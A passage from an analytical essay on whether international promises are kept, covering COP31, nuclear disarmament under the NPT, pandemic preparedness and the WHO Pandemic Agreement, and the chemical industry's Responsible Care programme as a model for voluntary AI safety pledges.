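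COP31 in Antalya was a failure in practical terms. The Paris Agreement and existing pledges remain in force, and nearly 100 countries backed an initiative to raise electricity's share of final energy use from about 21 percent to 35 percent by 2035. But governments did not agree on a baseline for tripling adaptation money, so the amount promised at Belém remains unclear. Tripling would mean $60 billion a year from a baseline of $20 billion, or $120 billion from a baseline of $40 billion. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) explains that settling the baseline was among African countries' highest priorities. Jasper Inventor of Greenpeace was glad to have stopped "a bad deal", but still called the result a failure for the communities most exposed to climate change.

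Rejecting an empty agreement helps future people only if somebody offers a better one. The ozone treaties grew stronger because governments kept returning to add real restrictions. The countries that refused the Antalya text will have their next chance at COP32 in Addis Ababa in November 2027. The EU's refusal will look principled if it brings money for adaptation and a schedule for closing its own coal and gas plants. If it only asks again for the wording missing from the Antalya text, the suspicion that it was protecting its budget will be harder to answer.

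## Have the nuclear-armed states kept their promise to disarm?

The main promise to get rid of nuclear weapons is in Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The promise is older than either climate treaty and has no measurable target like 2°C. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons, and in return the five promise to work towards giving up theirs. The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

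### What Article VI requires

Article VI requires each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline for disarmament and lists no steps toward it. During the drafting, several non-nuclear states wanted the article to include specific measures, such as a complete test ban, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept those measures out.

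Read narrowly, Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty only requires states to negotiate. Two governments could meet every year for fifty years, reject each other's terms every time, and still claim to have kept their promise. The International Court of Justice read the duty more strictly in a 1996 advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly. The judges were deeply divided over whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons to save itself from destruction, but they agreed unanimously that states must both pursue and "bring to a conclusion" disarmament talks. The opinion is not binding, and Christopher Ford, then a US official, argued in *Debating Disarmament* (2007) that Article VI requires only a sincere attempt to negotiate.

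In 2014, the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding ruling by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those cases went ahead. The court dismissed all three in 2016. It held that no legal dispute existed because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough to the three governments before filing. In the British case, the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president broke the tie. The court therefore never considered whether any of the states had negotiated disarmament in good faith.

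### The later promises

The NPT's parties had agreed to decide after twenty-five years how long it should last. This gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, since they could have extended it for a few years at a time and asked for progress before each renewal. In 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear-weapon states accepted a programme of disarmament measures. The parties added thirteen "practical steps" in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010.

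| Year | Promise | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Finish a complete test ban by the end of 1996 | Finished it on time, but it is still not in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| 1995 and 2000 | Negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, within five years by the 2000 version | Never got the negotiations going |
| 2000 | Bring the START II arms treaty into force and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day |
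| 2000 | An "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate all their nuclear weapons | None of the five has set a date |
| 2010 | Bring New START, a US-Russian treaty, into force | Did so in 2011, and both countries met its limits by 2018 |
| 2010 | Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The organisers postponed it and never held it |
| 2010 | Report on their disarmament work by 2014 | All five reported, and in 2015 they published a joint glossary of nuclear terms |

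The 2010 promises that the nuclear-weapon states kept required little of them. The American and Russian presidents had signed New START a month before the conference, so promising to bring it into force changed almost nothing in anyone's existing plans. The test ban is a better result than its legal status suggests, because none of the five has announced a nuclear test since 1996.

### Three conferences without agreement

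The parties review the NPT about every five years and can adopt a final document only by consensus. They last adopted one in 2010. In 2015, the United States blocked the text over the proposed Middle East conference. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, after four weeks, with a dispute over Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

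Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and that such conferences should not focus on these issues. If so, the failures are weak evidence about disarmament. But the 2015 deadlock was over a promise the parties had not kept, their 2010 agreement to hold the Middle East conference.

The disarmament section had also become much weaker before the talks collapsed. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the fourth revision with the first draft. Among the things Viet had removed or weakened to suit the parties were:

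- the urgency of disarmament
- criticism of countries for expanding their arsenals
- a call for a successor to New START
- the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely

The last of these would have addressed the main concern about the 1995 decision. The American representative said his government had been ready to join consensus on the weakened text.

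If the conference had adopted that text, governments could have presented it as progress, and it would have closely resembled a shadow solution. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the text "very modest" and thinks the conference showed strong rhetorical support for the treaty but weak follow-through. The open failure, which Viet called "disastrous for this regime", offered much less reassurance. The next conference is in 2031, so at least twenty-one years will pass between agreed final documents.

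### Fewer warheads, but more ready for use

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 percent. These are the estimates of Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a count that they keep up to date for the Federation of American Scientists:

| Country | Warheads available to the military | Total, including retired warheads |
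|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that the number of nuclear warheads available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, partly because they reassessed Russia's forces. The world total, including retired warheads, fell by about 54 from SIPRI's figure for the year before, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda expect new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. About 4,012 warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces,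 and 2,100 to 2,200 of these are on high alert.

All nine countries are also modernising their weapons. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Its new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 percent over budget, so the missile it replaces will stay in service until at least 2050. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. China added about 20 warheads in 2025 and now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it has far fewer warheads.

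Britain had intended to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing how many it has. A government that wants to disarm eventually might still replace an unsafe old missile, but Britain's changes are harder to reconcile with that aim.

### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's bases up to eighteen times a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but Drozdenko notes in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* (2026) that Russia continued to observe the limits.

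The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Five months earlier, Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not reply to Russia before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States wants a "modernized" treaty, and Trump wants it to include China. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts first. This is a reasonable request from a country with about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States, but it also lets each side wait for the other.

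The United States and Russia, the former parties to New START, could each expand their deployed arsenals quickly, because both have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that if the United States started a race, Russia could do this faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

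On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no deadline or format and did not commit to a treaty (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the meeting could be a starting point but that there were no grounds for expecting formal talks soon (Sputnik, 2026, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, a Chinese-language report from Russian state media).

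The declaration is hard to dismiss because the same sentence once preceded real disarmament. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it at Geneva in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping lead to the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole category of American and Soviet missiles, and to START I in 1991. But the five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022, and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. The declaration is therefore poor evidence of what the states that make it will do next.

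### Shadow solution or honest caution?

The case for calling Article VI a shadow solution is that the nuclear-weapon states have promised to disarm for more than half a century without setting a date, and have met only some of the deadlines they accepted for smaller steps. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states seem to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely. Diplomats praise disarmament at review conferences while defence ministries order missiles that will last for decades, which resembles the organised hypocrisy that Brunsson described. The non-nuclear states kept their side of the bargain, and since 1995 they have been unable to threaten to let the treaty lapse.

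By contrast, *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of agreements between the United States and Russia with dramatic cuts in their nuclear arsenals. Under the INF Treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors verify it. A government that only wanted to look concerned would not let foreign inspectors into its missile bases.

Only part of the fall was due to treaties, however. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of it happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements rather than a treaty. Some of the later reductions may resemble Kyoto's "hot air", because Russia could not have afforded to maintain the Soviet arsenal.

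The danger may also have fallen by much less than 83 percent. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that soot from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could block enough sunlight to starve more than two billion people, and that one between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion. Other scientists expect much less soot. But if Xia and colleagues are even roughly right, a few hundred warheads could cause a global catastrophe, and the cut from 70,000 to 12,000 still leaves far more than that.

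Many officials also sincerely believe that nuclear weapons keep the peace. They can point out that nobody has used one in war since 1945 and that the great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. If deterrence works, keeping the weapons also protects future people, and hasty disarmament could harm those people. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that disarmed countries would race to rebuild their bombs in a crisis, and that the first to finish might be tempted to use them.

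This is a good reason to disarm cautiously, but it doesn't explain well why the nuclear-armed states promised total elimination and then never said under what conditions it would be safe. The term "shadow solution" therefore fits the promise to eliminate nuclear weapons much better than the treaties that reduced their numbers.

### The test ban and the prohibition treaty

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests, and President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of them to win over the military and the Senate. The three countries went on to carry out hundreds of underground tests. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history were underground. The number of warheads in the world roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986.

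The treaty did reduce the danger from fallout, both for children then alive and for those born later. A UN scientific committee estimates that the average person's yearly radiation dose from testing peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. France and China did not sign, but both eventually moved their tests underground.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little about the danger of nuclear war, and may have made that danger easier to ignore. Parents had campaigned against the tests because they put radioactive strontium in milk, and much of the public pressure went away once testing moved underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had said in the treaty that they wanted to end all testing, but a complete ban took another thirty-three years to negotiate.

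The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the opposite weakness. It completely bans having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and 122 countries voted to adopt it in 2017. More than seventy have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has. Most members had already agreed under the NPT not to have nuclear weapons, so this part of the ban required no change from them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. It has therefore risen every year since governments adopted the ban.

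The ban has been largely symbolic so far, but this does not make it a shadow solution. Its members cannot dismantle other countries' weapons, and they don't claim to have solved the problem. They hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier campaigners did with landmines, and that could take decades. In 2022, they also set a deadline, which Article VI lacks. A nuclear-armed state that joins must destroy its weapons within ten years, with a possible extension.

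### What the missing date could cost

A small yearly risk becomes a large one over enough years. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year. The chance of getting through a century without one is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one nuclear war is about 63 percent.

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and estimates differ widely. Ord's estimate of a 5 percent chance of full-scale war over a century works out to about 0.05 percent a year. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated in 2008 that the yearly chance of a nuclear war starting from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was between 0.02 and 0.5 percent.

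| Yearly chance | Chance over 20 years | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% |

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same every year, when it probably rises sharply in a crisis and falls afterwards. But it shows why the date of disarmament matters. At 1 percent a year, the risk of nuclear war would reach 18 percent after twenty years and 39 percent after fifty. Most of the added risk would fall on people who had no say in the delay. The benefit of disarming sooner would be smaller if disarmament left some danger of a race to rearm, as Schelling feared.

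We can't tell from the long peace since 1945 which row of the table is right, because deterrence may have made the world quite safe or people may have been fairly lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of the seventy-seven years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been 46 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would have been about 10 percent.

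## What did governments do with pandemic warnings before and after COVID-19?

COVID-19 tested every government's pandemic plans only months after an unusually clear warning. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) described a real threat of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world's economy. The Board, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up the year before to check how ready the world was, concluded that "the world is not prepared".

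The Board had reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels made after the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic. It found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all, and blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect". This fits Wiener's view that people respond to disasters they can easily recall, though it suggests the effect wears off quickly.

The Board asked for seven actions and set indicators of progress for September 2020. Many of the indicators required plans, coordinators or commitments. A few were more concrete, such as $100 million a year for WHO's emergency fund and a UN exercise on the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen. COVID-19 appeared about three months after the Board made these requests, so nobody can say whether governments would otherwise have met the deadline. Their handling of their own earlier exercises is better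 evidence of neglect.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

| | Cygnus (UK) | Crimson Contagion (US) |
|---|---|---|
| When | October 2016 | January to August 2019 |
| Scenario | A flu pandemic in its seventh week, with up to half the population infected | A flu virus from China that infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000 |
| Main findings | Plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic, and social care was especially weak | Too little money, confusion over which agency was in charge, and too few American factories making protective equipment and medicines |
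| Time before COVID-19 | About three years | About four months |

Cygnus produced 22 recommendations, and by June 2020 the British government had finished work on only eight. Some of that work was useful, such as the draft emergency legislation for a flu pandemic that officials used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But much of the rest stopped when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Governments have to choose between emergencies, so this could be a real reason rather than an excuse. But it is a fairly weak reason, because the government's own risk register ranked pandemic flu among the gravest dangers the country faced.

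The United States had far less time to act on Crimson Contagion, since officials were still circulating a draft report in October 2019. But some of the problems it found were old. The government had handed out about 100 million masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them.

South Korea's government did act on a warning. In 2015, an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus, killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency, and it approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020. However, this warning was a real outbreak rather than an exercise like Cygnus.

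### What the UK inquiry found

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19. When she published her first report, *Module 1 Report* (Hallett, 2024), she said that the country's planning had "failed the citizens of all four nations" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). She also said that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*).

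The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with flu. It assumed that a new virus would spread whatever anyone did, so it concentrated on treating the sick and handling the dead. Cygnus could not test this assumption because it began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere. Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, covered a coronavirus. Participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, but the government had none ready in 2020.

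Civil Service World reports that the inquiry concluded that groupthink was, on balance, a "systemic flaw" and that turnover among ministers and civil servants had erased much of the memory of past exercises.

On Mele's account, self-deception requires a motive, so groupthink need not involve it. Planners had an honest reason to expect flu, because it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. They gave too little weight to the coronaviruses that caused SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, but nobody obviously gained from that mistake. The unfinished Cygnus recommendations are harder to excuse, because officials had written them down. Finishing them would have required money and staff, which gave officials a possible motive for delay.

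Hallett recommended that outsiders regularly challenge official advice, much as Bénabou's devil's advocates would, and that the UK hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government ran one called Pegasus in autumn 2025, its first on this scale since Cygnus. Its value will depend mainly on how many of its lessons the government fully implements.

### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

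In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions covered six subjects: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and wider risks such as political instability. The researchers weighted the answers to give each country a score out of 100.

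The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first, with a score of 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and the index concluded that no country was fully prepared. Even the United States ranked 175th for access to health care. Many of the index's questions asked whether a country had a plan or a law, which is easier to check than whether the plan would work, but also easier for a government to game.

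Both countries then suffered very high death tolls, and early studies suggested that the index was useless or even misleading. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded to COVID-19. Tess Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores reported more cases and deaths, the opposite of what the index implied.

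These comparisons can mislead because rich countries tend to have older populations and count their dead more carefully. An invented example shows how large the error can be:

| Deaths per million people | Older country with good records | Younger country with poor records |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 1,900 | 100 |
| Actual deaths | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths one would expect from its age structure | 2,500 | 500 |
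| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

After both corrections, the older country did better than expected and the younger country did twice as badly, although the reported figures make the older country look nineteen times worse.

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made corrections of this kind. They compared each country's estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, with what its age structure would predict. After also adjusting for national income, they found that countries with higher scores on the index had lower death rates.

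The result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. Ledesma and colleagues found it with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but could not reproduce it with those from WHO or *The Economist*. Many poor countries record deaths so badly that all three sources have to rely on models. Several of Ledesma's co-authors also worked for organisations that produce the index. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, which also adjusted for age, found no clear link between preparedness scores and infections or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better.

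So the early finding that preparation made things worse probably came from differences in population age and record-keeping. It is still uncertain whether the index predicts success. Even if it does on average, the United States did much worse than its first-place ranking would suggest.

### Did a good score breed complacency?

The UK's Covid inquiry found that Britain was "widely believed, in the UK and abroad" to be among the best-prepared countries, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that such assurances had comforted him. On 26 February 2020, President Trump showed reporters a chart of the index and pointed out that the United States came first.

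This shows that leaders used good ratings for reassurance. Trump also showed selective attention when he quoted the index's ranking but left out its warning that no country was ready. But Hancock had a motive to blame his advisers, and the index can't have caused much of the neglect. It came out only about two months before the first cases, and by then Britain had already let three years pass since Cygnus. If ratings did breed complacency, earlier ones must have caused most of it.

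Budget papers would be better evidence if they showed officials citing a good rating as a reason to turn down a request for masks or staff. Researchers could also compare countries that scored just above and just below the cutoff for the index's top tier. Those countries would be about equally prepared, so if the ones just above the cutoff later spent less on preparation, the label would be the likely cause. But few countries scored near the cutoff, and the pandemic changed every country's spending within months.

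### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

After COVID-19, governments spent three years negotiating a new treaty, and WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its stated aim is to prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. Most of the duties in the text, which WHO (2025) published, come with a phrase that lets a government decide how much to do:

| Article | What countries must do | Qualification |
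|---|---|---|
| 4: prevention | Make and carry out plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks | "subject to the availability of resources" |
| 6: health systems | Keep health systems able to withstand a pandemic | "within the means and resources at its disposal" |
| 11: technology | Promote the transfer of know-how for making vaccines and drugs | "as mutually agreed" |
| 14: stockpiles | Avoid hoarding during a pandemic emergency | The text says "should", not "shall" |
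| 18: finance | Strengthen funding | "to the extent feasible" |

The agreement has no sanctions. Countries will report on what they have done, but the body that reads the reports, like the compliance committee under the Paris Agreement, must be "non-punitive" and can only make non-binding recommendations. Once a country has belonged for two years, it can leave by giving a year's notice.

Some of these qualifications are reasonable. A very poor country can't be expected to build laboratories it can't afford, and the Africa Group resisted ambitious surveillance duties during the negotiations for this reason. The Global Health Technologies Coalition (2025) notes that poorer countries asked for money to meet the new duties and that the text did not fully meet this request. But the same phrases also excuse a rich country that prefers to spend its money elsewhere.

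Article 12 is the strongest provision in the WHO Pandemic Agreement. In a pandemic emergency, legally binding contracts would require each participating manufacturer to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it makes them, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. If manufacturers made 10 billion doses of vaccine and all took part, WHO would get 2 billion. If the makers of only a quarter of the doses took part, it would get 500 million. Governments have not finished the annex that will define a participating manufacturer.

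Countries can't sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt that annex. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to come into force. WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 and came into force 21 months after it was adopted. At the same pace, an annex adopted in May 2027 would bring the agreement into force in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began to spread.

Some important countries may never join the treaty. Eleven countries abstained in the committee vote, including Russia, Italy, Poland and Iran, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the treaty. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government would have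 no duty to encourage them.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

The annex would create a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing, in which countries share viruses and genetic sequences and get vaccines, drugs, tests and money in return. To make a vaccine, companies need quick access to samples of a new virus or its genetic sequence. Many of the countries where a new virus might appear are poor, while a small number of mostly richer countries make nearly all the vaccines.

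Poorer countries have good reasons to doubt they would get their share. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from the region within days. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine dose.

Suppose that reporting a virus early costs a country 2 units in lost trade and tourism, and that getting vaccines in return is worth 5. The country gains by sharing only if it thinks the chance of getting the vaccines is above 40 percent. It also has to share the virus's sequence first, and can't take it back once a company has it. A promise without a contract therefore depends entirely on goodwill, at a time when every government wants vaccines for its own voters. The first generation of polluters had a similar advantage over the second, but here both sides are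 alive and can sign a contract in advance, and the countries with the viruses can refuse to share until they get one.

Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two competing models. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and it wants users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer several kinds of access. The EU worries that blanket contracts from the earliest stages of research would slow science, burden small companies, and drive users to get data elsewhere.

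The argument over anonymity may matter most in practice. Rich countries want people to be able to download pathogen sequences without identifying themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Scientists like this because it is fast, but anonymous downloads would make it nearly impossible to tell which companies had used a sequence and owed something for it. Companies may not need a physical sample, since Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had put online.

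Countries also disagree about when to notify WHO. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that many rich countries want governments to do so within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen, while others want to assess the risk first. Some rich countries also want access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies without promising vaccines for those emergencies.

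### Delay or refusal?

The Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex was due in May 2026. On 22 May, WHO's members extended the deadline to May 2027, and on 13 November a ninth round of talks ended without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says they reaffirmed the new deadline. The negotiators reported "significant progress" and will meet three more times before the deadline, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

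One could see this as a typical shadow solution. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the agreement "historic" in 2025, although its most important part was missing. Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025) objects that nobody made clear to the public that countries could not yet sign it. In autumn 2026, the UN General Assembly welcomed the agreement in a political declaration and called for negotiators to finish the annex. Companies in rich countries can already download many sequences for free, so their governments lose little by waiting.

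The other reading is that poorer countries are refusing an empty promise, as the island states did when they rejected the Antalya text. More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025, according to Buder, and people who are stalling don't usually write down in detail what they would accept. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience", and that Indonesia said no country wanted to depend on charity.

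Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO in 2007, after learning that a foreign company was using one of its viruses to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011, governments agreed on a framework for pandemic flu under which manufacturers sign contracts to supply WHO. Indonesia's refusal may have slowed the tracking of a dangerous virus, but it helped produce a firmer deal.

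Voluntary sharing has a much worse record. Under the UN biodiversity convention, governments set up the Cali Fund to collect payments from companies that profit from genetic data, and expected it to raise about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026, it had received $10,588, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). No major drug company had paid anything. Governments had not yet settled the fund's rules, which may explain some of the shortfall.

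The second reading explains the dispute over the annex better, though it doesn't imply that the rich countries are insincere. The EU's model also includes legally binding contracts, so the two sides disagree mainly about who would have to sign them and when. The main agreement is closer to a shadow solution, because governments applauded a text whose prevention duties depend largely on what each of them decides it can afford.

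Even a justified refusal has a downside. Tedros told negotiators in November that they did not need "a perfect system for all time", much the same argument Deleuze made in defence of Kyoto. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who now co-chairs the talks, had already warned against losing momentum in September.

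If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year, a system that works for the next twenty years will face 0.20 such pandemics on average, and one that starts a year later will face 0.19. By this rough calculation, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the system at least 5 percent more effective, which binding contracts could easily do. But this assumes that the extra year produces those contracts and that governments couldn't have added them to a weaker annex later.

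### Money pledged and money needed

In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide, and that poorer countries needed $10.5 billion a year more in international funding than they were getting. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund that year to help fill the gap. In its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, it awarded $885 million, about 4 percent of the $21 billion shortfall over two years.

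The fund says these grants attracted about $6 billion more from governments and other lenders. If all of that was new money, the total would cover about a third of the two-year gap. But some of those governments would probably have spent part of it anyway, so the true effect is smaller. Similarly, a country can get credit under a climate treaty for cuts it had already planned.

The WHO assembly that adopted the Pandemic Agreement also raised members' compulsory contributions by 20 percent, an increase of the kind the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had asked for in 2019. But with the United States leaving, the assembly had to approve a 2026–27 budget about a fifth smaller than WHO had first proposed. In August 2025, the American health department began canceling 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, though Moderna had made a vaccine of this type so quickly.

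These sums are small compared with the losses they are meant to prevent. By Cutler and Summers' estimate, one pandemic like COVID-19 every century would cost the United States an average of $160 billion a year. If paying the entire $10.5 billion gap cut the risk by 7 percent, the country's expected savings would exceed the cost even if it paid alone.

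## Do voluntary AI safety pledges change what companies do?

AI companies made their first major safety pledges to a government in 2023, so there has been little time to see their effects. American chemical manufacturers and electric utilities made similar pledges decades earlier, and researchers have compared their pollution with that of companies that did not.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required every member to adopt ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. Members had to reduce waste, for example, but each decided by how much. They assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled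 no members for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

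The companies that joined the programme polluted more than similar companies, and they did not close the gap. After 1990, companies outside the programme increased their yearly rate of emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suspect that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that let companies answer critics by pointing to the programme.

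The evidence that the programme failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. In some of the tests that controlled for lasting differences between companies, chance could explain the members' slower progress. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the drop to public pressure and more efficient production. Someone who looked only at members might easily have credited Responsible Care instead. Kyoto's effect was similarly hard to judge, because a country could meet its limit through changes that would have happened anyway.

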